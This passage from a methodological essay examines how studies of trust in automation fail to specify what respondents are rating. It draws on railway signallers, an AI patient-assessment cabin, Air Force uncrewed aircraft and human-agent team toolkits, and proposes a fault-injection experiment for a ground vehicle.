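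These signals can help identify the object of trust because they show when the operator reacted. If the radio drops at noon and the planner makes a wrong turn five minutes later, a researcher can see which event made the operator sweat or produced a signal of surprise. But the operator may not lose trust in the component that caused the reaction. An operator surprised by a wrong turn might blame the planner or a late map update, and the signal would look the same either way, so the researcher would still have to ask the operator which one they blamed.

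### Whether behaviour is more objective

Researchers sometimes prefer behavioural measures because they seem more objective than questionnaires. Walker and colleagues define an objective measure as one that different evaluators score consistently, and they distinguish this from validity. A log of takeovers is very objective by this definition, since two researchers can agree that the operator took over four times in an hour. Operators also can't inflate the count by agreeing with every statement, as they can on a questionnaire. But the researchers could still disagree about whether the four takeovers showed distrust of the planner.

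Behavioural measures also avoid the problem of wording, because operators do not have to decide whether "the system" includes the map or whether software can be deceptive. But the task and its controls determine which differences in trust operators can express. An operator who has only a stop button will press it whether they distrust the planner, the radio or the map. With separate controls for rejecting a route, testing the radio and refreshing the map, the log would be a better indication of which component the operator distrusted, though an operator might still refresh the map because they suspected the planner.

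Researchers can lose some of this information when they analyse the data. Kohn and colleagues give the example of an operator who follows advice four times out of five, which becomes a "trust rate" of 0.8. If the operator refused the advice just after the radio dropped, the timing would be a clue to what the operator distrusted, but the rate leaves out the timing.

Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with questionnaires so that researchers can separate the effect of trust from that of other factors, such as workload. This works best when both measures concern the same object. If the aviators had rated their trust in the automation for each task, the researchers could have tested whether the aviators delegated the tasks whose automation they trusted most. If the aviators had not delegated those tasks, workload, self-confidence or the controls would have been a more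 convincing explanation for their choices.

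## Surveys of people who work with automation

Most participants in the experiments described so far used a machine for an hour or two and lost little if it failed. People who use automation at work can lose more, and they also know who made the tool, how well their training prepared them and whom their managers blame when it goes wrong. An operator who has supervised the ground vehicle for five years might give it a low rating because its maker never answers fault reports, even if the planner, radio and map all work. *Trust and distrust in information systems at the workplace* (2018) noted that there were few systematic studies of whether employees trust the information systems they use.

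### Railway signallers

For *Understanding Is Key*, a researcher watched 21 signallers at four control centres for 90 minutes each, three of them twice, and recorded every five seconds what they were doing. All had at least five years' experience with ARS, which sets routes from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers can switch ARS off, block it on one stretch of track or set a route before it does. They spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening.

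Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements on a five-point scale. The researchers compared eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened a lot, relative to others at the same workstation. The table shows how many statements the two groups rated significantly differently.

| Quality | What the statements concern | Statements | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
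| Understanding | What ARS does, how it works, why it makes its decisions | 3 | 2 (how, why) |
| Competence | Signalling as well as a person, in normal running, in disruption | 3 | 0 |
| Predictability | Foreseeing its next action, its unpredictability, its consistency | 3 | 1 (unpredictability) |
| Reliability | Being available, working as it should, repeating its decisions | 3 | 1 (working as it should) |
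| Faith | Confidence in a doubtful decision, certainty that it will cope | 2 | 1 (coping) |
| Feedback | Giving explicit information on its intended actions | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness | Performing in varied circumstances | 1 | 0 |
| Dependability | Doing its job | 1 | 0 |
| Attachment | Preferring to use it | 1 | 0 |
| Overall trust | "I trust ARS" | 1 | 1 |

The signallers who intervened little rated ARS more favourably than the others on all seven statements, including those about feedback, understanding and overall trust, but the researchers did not correlate the individual statements with "I trust ARS".

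They conclude that understanding may matter more than competence in safety-critical work, where the automation is already reliable and the staff are well trained. But the signallers largely agreed about ARS's competence. They all thought that it performs well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed with the statement that it performs well in disruption. A statement that everyone answers alike can't distinguish two groups, even if it concerns something that matters to all of them. Average trust in ARS was only neutral, perhaps partly because it performs poorly in disruption.

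The competence statements are about the software's decisions, but "I understand how ARS works" is about the signaller's own knowledge, which might come from training, colleagues or years of watching trains. Answers about feedback should depend on the display, but ARS does not show which route it will set next, and signallers at the same workstation presumably had the same screens. A better display is therefore unlikely to explain why the signallers who intervened little rated ARS higher for feedback. They may have learned to anticipate ARS, or their good opinion of it may have raised all their answers. Redesigning the screen might therefore not improve the ratings.

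It is also unclear whether understanding reduces intervention. A signaller who understands ARS has less need to step in, but one who leaves it alone also sees more of its decisions and can learn from them. How often a signaller intervenes may not even be stable. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, although neither day had problems.

With groups of eight and five, a difference has to be about 1.25 standard deviations to reach significance, so the study could have missed all but very large differences in competence ratings. Still, ratings of "I trust ARS" were associated with behaviour, unlike the Army aviators' ratings of "the system". One reason may be that the signallers were rating a single tool they had known for years.

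### Patients in an assessment cabin

In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, Russ, Mross and colleagues (2025) tested an AI platform at Marburg University Hospital in Germany. The respondents were 20 patients with non-urgent complaints, not hospital staff. Each spent about ten minutes in a cabin where an avatar asked about their symptoms while sensors measured their heart rate, breathing, temperature and blood oxygen. Ada, a commercial symptom checker, structured the answers, and a language model then suggested a diagnosis and wrote a report for the medical staff.

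The patients completed Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, which has separate subscales for the system and its developers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.62 for performance, 4.12 for understandability and 4.40 for the developers' intentions.

The three scores average 4.05, which suggests that patients trusted the platform quite well, but this average does not show that they thought better of the developers' motives than of the machine's competence. The average falls to 3.92 if each item in the three subscales counts equally. It falls to 3.58 if all 19 items are included, partly because patients rated their familiarity with such systems at only 1.62, which does not reflect on the platform.

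Russ and colleagues did not test whether the three scores differed. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the 0.78 gap between the scores for developers and performance is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 people, but the 0.28 gap between the scores for developers and understandability could be due to chance.

A score of 3.62 for performance may also mean that patients didn't know how well the platform performed. The report went to the medical staff, and ten minutes in a cabin gave patients little chance to learn whether the suggested diagnosis was right. They had better evidence about how easy the platform was to use, and all of them strongly agreed that it was easy. The score for understandability may therefore be due in large part to the avatar and the screen.

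It is less clear whom the patients meant by "the developers". The hospital's researchers had built the platform, but outside companies had made the symptom checker and the language model. The patients might have meant any of these, or the hospital that was about to treat them. Study staff had approached them in the waiting room, and some patients may have been reluctant to criticise people they had just met. Five of the 25 patients approached had declined, so those who took part may have been unusually open to the technology.

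### Trust in the provider and in the tool

Muir proposed in 1994 that researchers map a "network of trust" around a technical system. Her network included the system, which can be trusted but can't trust anyone, and its designers, its operators, management and society. For example, operators have to trust management to balance safety against productivity, and management has to trust operators to control the system correctly.

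*Why different trust relationships matter for information systems users* (Söllner, Hoffmann and Leimeister, 2015) adapted this idea to software. In the study, 173 students tried a prototype app for arranging events with friends, then answered separate questions about their trust in the app, its provider, the internet and the community of internet users. The researchers acted as the provider. This was a campus experiment rather than a workplace survey, but few studies separate trust in a tool from trust in its maker so clearly.

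The researchers fitted a statistical model in which trust in one object could affect trust in another, and both could affect people's intention to use the app. Students whose trust in the provider was one standard deviation higher had about 0.53 standard deviations more trust in the app, with the other factors in the model held constant. The total effect on intention to use the app was 0.53 for trust in the app and 0.46 for trust in the provider. Trust in the provider affected intention only indirectly, through trust in the app and through how useful and easy to use the app seemed. Trust in the internet had a small total effect (0.11), and trust in other internet users had almost no effect.

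A rating of the app could therefore partly reflect its provider, even though the questions named the app. But the students answered all the questions in one sitting, and the researchers chose the direction of the effects in advance, so liking the app may instead have led students to trust its provider more. That seems quite likely, since the session gave them little else to judge the provider by.

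A later study avoids some of these problems. Söllner's *Same Same But Different?* followed 234 students after their university introduced a new information system, provided by its own IT centre. The students answered three questionnaires over several weeks, which measured trust before measuring what it was supposed to predict.

| Factor | Effect on trust in the system | Effect on trust in the provider |
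|---|---|---|
| Being able to customise the system | 0.45 | Not significant |
| Provider's appreciation of feedback | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Quality of the provider's communication | Not significant | 0.36 |

Trust in the system predicted use of it (0.36) but not loyalty to the provider, while trust in the provider predicted loyalty (0.67) but not use of the system. The two kinds of trust were only weakly correlated and had largely different causes and consequences, which is unusually good evidence that people can distinguish two objects of trust.

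The low correlation seems to conflict with the close link in the app experiment. The correlation may have been lower because the students had dealt with the IT centre in other ways, so their opinion of it did not depend on one product. The operator of the ground vehicle might likewise distinguish the vehicle from its maker more easily after using several of the maker's products.

### Doctrine, training and permissions

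In armed forces, rules and training also affect what people are willing to do with a machine. The US Air Force is testing collaborative combat aircraft, semi-autonomous uncrewed aircraft that will operate alongside crewed fighters. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one of the uncrewed aircraft, recalls a live test in which the agent only had to hold its altitude and speed inside an area on a map. When the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, Search stepped in and gave it a heading.

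That turn was a mistake, but Search argues that an agent's unexpected behaviour can also be correct. Existing procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, so operators under stress will reject anything they don't understand. Search wants a manual that teaches operators to judge such behaviour and sets out their responsibility for it. Without one, Search writes, they will have "no reason to trust these systems".

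*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, puts more weight on experience from simulations and exercises, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, wants to build trust through leadership, culture and risk management instead of relying only on technical transparency. These are the opinions of officials and a pilot and aren't based on measurements of operators' trust, but they suggest factors that a survey of operators might pick up.

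Training can change trust in the agent itself, because an operator who has watched the ground vehicle's planner handle a hundred simulated routes has better evidence about it. A general course on AI, such as the baseline training for all airmen described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*, gives no evidence about any particular machine. Permissions affect dependence more directly than they affect trust. If the rules forbid the vehicle to choose its own route, the operator will steer by hand no matter how good they think the planner is.

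Rules about responsibility may affect trust in the organisation. An operator who expects to be blamed for the planner's mistakes might call the vehicle too risky to use even if they think the planner is excellent. These rules can also change while the software stays the same. In June 2026, according to War on the Rocks, a national security memorandum ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that the weapons "respect the chain of command". Higher operator ratings after the rewrite would not necessarily mean that the agent had improved.

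The name of the aircraft may also be ambiguous. Search explains that the design separates the control software from the airframe, so one agent could in theory fly several types of aircraft. A pilot who distrusts a particular model could be thinking of its engine or of software that other models share. A faulty update could also suddenly make an agent with a good record unreliable.

### Faults that nobody planned

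Researchers at a workplace cannot choose which part of a system fails, whereas an experimenter can make the planner fail while the radio and the map keep working. Three of the 24 railway observations took place during larger infrastructure problems, which slightly affected the signallers' work. The statistical comparison excluded all three, two because of the disruption and one because the signaller had already taken part. It therefore covers ordinary days, although the signallers criticised ARS mainly for its performance in disruption.

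The signallers' ratings also drew on at least five years of events the researchers had not seen. A signaller who distrusts ARS may remember a bad decision by the software, an error in its timetable data, or a manager's reaction to a delay. The questionnaire would record the same answer in each case.

Trust scores from different workplaces are hard to compare when the questionnaires are worded differently. The signallers rated statements adapted to their work, while the patients completed a German version of Körber's questionnaire. General trust averaged 3.92 among the patients and was about neutral among the signallers, but this doesn't show that people trust the cabin more than ARS. The signallers had also spent years correcting ARS's mistakes, while the patients had spent ten minutes with the cabin and were unlikely to notice any mistakes it made.

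## How to specify the object of trust in a study

We can write the mixture of opinions behind a rating of the ground vehicle as a formula:

score = a × (trust in the agent) + s × (trust in the rest of the system) + i × (trust in the interface) + error

In this simplified example, the agent is the route planner, the rest of the system is the radio, and the interface is the map. The weights a, s and i add up to 1 and show how much each part counts towards the operator's answer. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a bad mood or a habit of giving high ratings. The formula shows how little a researcher can learn from one score, although real opinions may not combine by addition.

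### One score and several unknowns

The researcher knows only the score, and a single equation is not enough to work out three levels of trust and their weights. The table shows how two operators could give the same score for different reasons. It uses invented numbers on a scale from 1 to 7, with no error included.

| Operator | Trust in planner | Trust in radio | Trust in map | Weights (a, s, i) | Score |
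|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Operator 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.5 |

Operator 1 trusts the planner but not the radio, while Operator 2 trusts the radio but not the planner. If a new radio raised Operator 1's trust in the radio to 6, their score would rise to 5.5. The same radio would not help Operator 2, who needs a better planner.

Operators can also give different scores when they have the same opinion of every part. Suppose Operator 3 agrees with Operator 1 but hardly thinks about the radio or the map when answering, so the weights are 0.8 for the vehicle and 0.1 each for the radio and the map. Operator 3's score is 5.4, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that Operator 3 trusts the vehicle more than Operator 1 does.

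The weights may also shift after a failure. Suppose an operator's trust is 6 for the planner, 5 for the radio and 5 for the map, which gives a score of 5.5 with Operator 1's weights. The radio then fails, and trust in it drops to 2. With the same weights, the score would fall to 4.75. But if the failure also makes the operator think mostly about the radio, so that the weights become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the score falls to 3.4. The shift of attention accounts for 1.35 points of the 2.1-point drop. Muir and Moray's finding that trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour would fit such a shift.

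Even when a study asks separate questions about the planner, the radio and the map, each answer can reflect trust in more than one of them. The researcher therefore also needs to vary how the parts perform. If the radio fails, and ratings of the radio fall by 3 points while ratings of the planner fall by 0.3, this suggests that trust in the radio counts a tenth as much in answers about the planner as in answers about the radio. The calculation assumes that the failure changed only trust in the radio, and not how much trust in each part contributes to each answer. The researcher cannot take this assumption for granted.

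### A procedure for naming and testing the object

No single step solves the problem, but these nine together would show much more than one rating of "the system".

1. Start from the decision that the measurement serves. An engineer choosing between new planning software and a better radio needs separate ratings of the planner and the radio. A commander choosing between the vehicle and a human driver needs a rating of everything that gets the supplies to the depot.

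2. List what respondents might be rating. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, gives four possibilities: the AI, the human teammates, the mixed team and the organisation using the system. For a machine that people see through a screen, the list should also include the interface, the sensors and links, and the makers.

3. Name the chosen object and show it to respondents. The researcher could highlight the planner on a diagram and add, "The route planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path. It does not include the radio or the map." To check that respondents understand, the researcher can describe a wrong turn, a lost signal and a late marker, and ask which part is at fault in each case.

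4. Ask the same items about at least one other object. "I can rely on the route planner" becomes "I can rely on the radio link". In the 2022 vehicle study, operators rated their vehicle, their teammates and their team in this way. The items have to suit every object, which rules out words such as "underhanded".

5. Cause a fault in one object at a time, and make the faults equally costly. If the planner's fault delays the supplies by an hour and the radio's fault delays them by five minutes, trust may fall further after the planner's fault only because the delay was longer.

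6. Predict which scores should move before collecting any data. Predictions that a score will stay level need particular care, because a small study can easily miss a real fall. The researcher can set a margin, such as half a point, and conclude that the score stayed level only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin.

7. Match the behavioural measure to the same object. Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, describe a search-and-rescue simulation in which a participant works with two drones and two ground vehicles. Participants can open performance statistics for one agent, a subteam, all the agents of one type or the whole team. A researcher can therefore compare how often someone checks a particular drone with how that person rates the same drone.

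8. Ask respondents what they were rating. It is best to ask after the last rating, since the question could affect later answers, and to let people reply in their own words before showing them any list of parts.

9. Report the exact wording, including the noun, any definition that respondents saw, the order of the questions and every change to a published scale.

Survey researchers have used the eighth step to study trust in other people. *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions* asked half of its respondents whether they could trust "most people" and asked the other half about "people in your local area". It then asked everyone to describe who had come to mind.

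Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How valid are trust survey measures*, also used open questions of this kind and trained software to classify the answers. Questions that mentioned "strangers" best captured trust in unknown people, while questions about specific situations seemed to make respondents think more about people they knew. Adding detail to a question can therefore bring the wrong object to mind, so researchers should test more precise wording before assuming it is better.

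### Applying the procedure to the ground vehicle

Suppose an engineer has the money to repair only one part of the ground vehicle. A researcher randomly assigns operators to four groups, and each operator supervises three drives. The first drive goes well for everyone. In the second, one group gets a planner fault, one a radio fault, one a late map and one no fault. Operators approve every turn on the map, so a late map slows the vehicle. The researcher adjusts the faults so that each delays the supplies by ten minutes.

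After each of the first two drives, operators rate their trust in the planner, the radio, the map and "the whole vehicle, including its radio and map". Before the second set of ratings, the researcher tells them what caused any delay. The researcher waits until the third drive, which has no faults, to log what the operators do, because anyone would test a radio link while it was down, however much they generally trusted it.

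The table shows the changes to expect, compared with the group that had no fault, if operators judge each part separately.

| Fault in second drive | Planner rating | Radio rating | Map rating | Whole-vehicle rating | Action to expect more often in third drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner chooses soft ground | Falls | Level | Level | Falls | Rejecting a route |
| Radio drops twice | Level | Falls | Level | Falls | Testing the link |
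| Map runs twenty seconds late | Level | Level | Falls | Falls | Refreshing the map |

If every rating fell equally after every fault, the questions would have measured one general opinion, despite naming four objects. More likely, most of the predictions would hold, but the late map, for example, might also lower ratings of the planner. Operators know by then that the map was late, so they should not be blaming the planner for turns it did not miss. Either their distrust of the map has spread to the planner or they have interpreted "planner" loosely. Rejecting more routes in the third drive would suggest real distrust of the planner. Operators' own accounts of what they were rating would also help distinguish the two explanations.

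The researcher could also run a version in which operators do not learn the cause of the delay. If the late map lowers ratings of the planner only in that version, the map is misleading operators about the planner, and the engineer may be able to fix this by showing the age of the map data on the screen.

The engineer can use the whole-vehicle ratings, together with how often each part fails, to choose which part to repair. Suppose the ratings fall by 1.5 points after the planner fault and by 0.9 points after the radio fault. If the planner fails on one drive in 20 and the radio on one drive in four, the average loss per drive is 0.075 points for the planner and 0.225 for the radio. Repairing the radio would then be the better choice, if the repairs cost the same and would work equally well.

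An experiment like this needs about 64 people per group, or 256 for all four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Few researchers can recruit that many trained operators. They would need fewer if each operator experienced every fault, each on a different day. Since a fault can affect trust after the repair, they would have to vary the order of the faults.

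### What published guidance covers

Kohn and colleagues recommend that researchers use measures with face validity, relate their measures to a model of trust, understand what a measure captures before using it, recognise that different measures may capture different facets of trust, and show that several measures agree. These facets are stages of trust, such as perceived trustworthiness, attitude and behaviour, rather than different objects of trust.

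Checking face validity (whether the items appear to measure what they should) might lead a researcher to notice a badly chosen noun, but a researcher could follow all five recommendations and still ask about trust in "the system". Trust ratings and takeovers could even agree because both respond to the radio, which might give the researcher false reassurance.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes software that the US Army Research Laboratory built to measure trust in teams. Researchers can use the software to send questionnaires to participants during an experiment and to analyse how team members communicate. According to *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023), it can assess one individual's trust in another, an individual's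 trust in the team, and team-level trust, which combines individuals' scores.

The user guide has seven steps for setting up a study. Researchers choose questionnaires, when to use them and, where relevant, a layout for the communication network. None of the steps involves specifying who or what participants will rate, so the object of trust depends on the questionnaire. The guide describes both the Jian scale and one by Muir and Moray as measures of "system trustworthiness". The software also includes seven scales by Jackson and colleagues on separate topics, such as how visible the system's behaviour is and how aware people are of delays. These could help researchers distinguish problems with the display or the link from problems with the agent. Researchers can also add questionnaires, so they could use the software for the ground-vehicle experiment if they wrote their own questions.

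The software shows high trust in green and low trust in red. Neubauer, Baker and colleagues suggest that a later version might use green for appropriate trust and red for trust that is too high or too low. This would be more useful, but it would require knowing the object of trust. A rating of 3 out of 10 might be red for a good planner, because the trust is too low, and green for a bad radio, because the trust is appropriate.

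Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, compare measures by eight criteria:

- sensitivity to small changes
- diagnosticity, or how well a measure explains why trust is high or low
- selectivity, or how well it separates trust from other things, such as stress
- obtrusiveness
- how often it provides data
- reliability
- affordability
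- the time and effort it takes

None of these criteria covers the object of trust. Selectivity comes closest, but a scale could separate trust from stress perfectly and still mix trust in the planner with trust in the radio. The paper leaves multiple trust targets to future work.

In their later search-and-rescue study, Ficke and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they trusted "each of the following to do what is expected of them" for the rest of the mission, listing each agent and the whole team. They cite Körber for the principle that a single question about trust should specify the trustee. They also chose a longer scale, by Wildman and colleagues, partly because it was designed to allow for several trustees.

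But their levels are the individual agent, the subteam and the team, and do not separate an agent from its sensors or display. In one of the planned failures, participants learn that an agent missed a bomb and that civilians died. A participant who then trusts the drone less could be blaming its software or its camera.

The most recent guidelines come from three workshops on trust in human-AI teams. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to match their measures to their definition of trust, and to treat reliance as trust only if they define trust as a behaviour. They also want researchers to describe the team's members, its goals and how the members depend on each other. A good description would help readers guess what respondents were rating, but they do not advise researchers to tell respondents which object of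 trust to rate.

Tielman and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They describe separating trust in an agent from trust in the people behind it as an open challenge. These people include the company that supplies an AI and the manager who introduces it to a team.

*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* says most directly that a study of a human-AI team should identify the referent, or object, of trust. It adds that trust in one object is not a substitute for trust in another, even if the two affect each other. But a researcher can identify the object in a paper without making it clear to participants. Also, none of these lists of objects includes the interface.

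### Whether respondents can separate the parts

Some operators may have no separate opinions of the planner and the radio, and would have to guess if asked about each. A "don't know" option would reduce the guessing, and the fault experiment would help show whether operators distinguish between the two. If operators cannot tell the parts apart even when they know the cause of a delay, the researcher should report one score for the whole vehicle. This finding would also help a designer, who could add separate indicators for the planner, the radio and the map, and repeat the test.

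Operators who are told the cause may guess which rating the researcher expects to fall. Their behaviour in the third drive is a partial check, because an operator might lower the radio rating to be helpful but would have less reason to keep interrupting other work to test the link.

### The cost of extra questions

Ficke and colleagues warn that questionnaires become more disruptive when people have to rate every member of a team. In the search-and-rescue study, participants answer a single question about each of four agents and the team every ten minutes for an hour, for a total of 30 answers. Using the 12-item Jian scale instead would require 360.

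Asking many questions could change what the researcher is trying to measure. Kohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeatedly filling in a six-item workload questionnaire raised people's workload by 18%. An operator who keeps stopping to rate the radio may also miss a warning from the planner and trust the planner less as a result.

A reasonable compromise is to ask one question per object during the task and use a longer scale at a few points when an interruption does less harm. The search-and-rescue study follows this pattern, with an eight-item scale before, halfway through and after the mission. Single questions are less reliable than longer scales, so the researcher gives up some precision to learn more about the object of trust.

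Asking about several parts may also exaggerate the differences between them. An operator who has just given the radio a 3 might give the planner a 6 to show that it was not to blame, but would have given it a 5 if asked only about the planner. To check for this, the researcher can have some operators rate only the planner. If their average rating matches the average from operators who rated all the parts, the extra questions probably had little effect on the planner's rating.

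### Decisions that need a single score

The commander who has to choose between the vehicle and a human driver needs to know whether operators trust the whole vehicle enough to send it, not which part they distrust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues that a mission can suffer if trust in either an agent or the system falls below the level that a cooperative task requires. The aim is therefore to have enough trust for the task rather than as much as possible.

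A direct rating of the whole vehicle is likely to show whether an operator would send it out better than an average of separate ratings of its parts. An operator who rates the planner 7, the map 7 and the radio 1 has an average of 5, but might refuse to send a vehicle that could lose contact at any moment.

The researcher still has to define the whole, for instance by saying whether it includes the mechanic who maintains the vehicle. If the questionnaire also covers the parts, the question about the whole should come first, so that the operator does not just average their earlier answers. If the score for the whole is too low, finding out why will require separate ratings of the parts.

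### Trust as part of an interaction

In 2021, Chiou and Lee proposed a different, relational view of trust, which the National Academies committee adopted in much of its advice. In this view, trust develops through repeated exchanges between a person and an automated agent. It depends on the choices open to each and on how each one's choice affects the result of the other's.

Suppose the ground vehicle can wait for a second vehicle or go on alone, and the operator can hold the second vehicle back or send it ahead. Waiting makes sense only if the operator sends the second vehicle. Trust here concerns how the operator and the ground vehicle will act together, so a question about the planner's reliability would leave much of it unmeasured.

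The committee therefore wants researchers to study trust as a process and to measure cooperation as well as reliance and compliance. One of its examples is a strain test, in which a team member helps another to its own disadvantage. If the vehicle arrived late because it had stopped to relay a signal for a colleague's vehicle, its delivery record would worsen, but the operators might trust it more.

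This view seriously challenges the idea that a person holds a fixed amount of trust in each part. Chiou and Lee also question how much it matters whether trust matches the machine's abilities. For instance, if the operator and the planner do well on the same terrain and badly on the same terrain, it makes little difference which of them chooses the route.

A researcher who studies trust in an exchange still has to say who takes part in it. The committee notes that Chiou and Lee's model covers only two agents. An operator who works with a planner, a colleague and a second vehicle takes part in several exchanges, so a question about "the interaction" would be as vague as one about "the system". To improve the exchange, the engineer also has to change something specific, such as how long the planner waits or the speed of the radio.

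The relational view is harder to reconcile with the formula, which adds up a separate contribution from each part. Researchers can test whether the effects add up by including a group whose vehicle has two faults at once. Suppose the average whole-vehicle rating is 5.5 with no fault, 4.0 with a planner fault and 4.5 with a radio fault. If the effects add up, the rating with both faults should be 3.0. It might instead be 1.8, because operators can use a working radio to correct the planner's mistakes but can only watch without one. In that case, the researcher should report how much operators trust the combination of planner and radio, since the effect of a fault in one depends on whether the other works.
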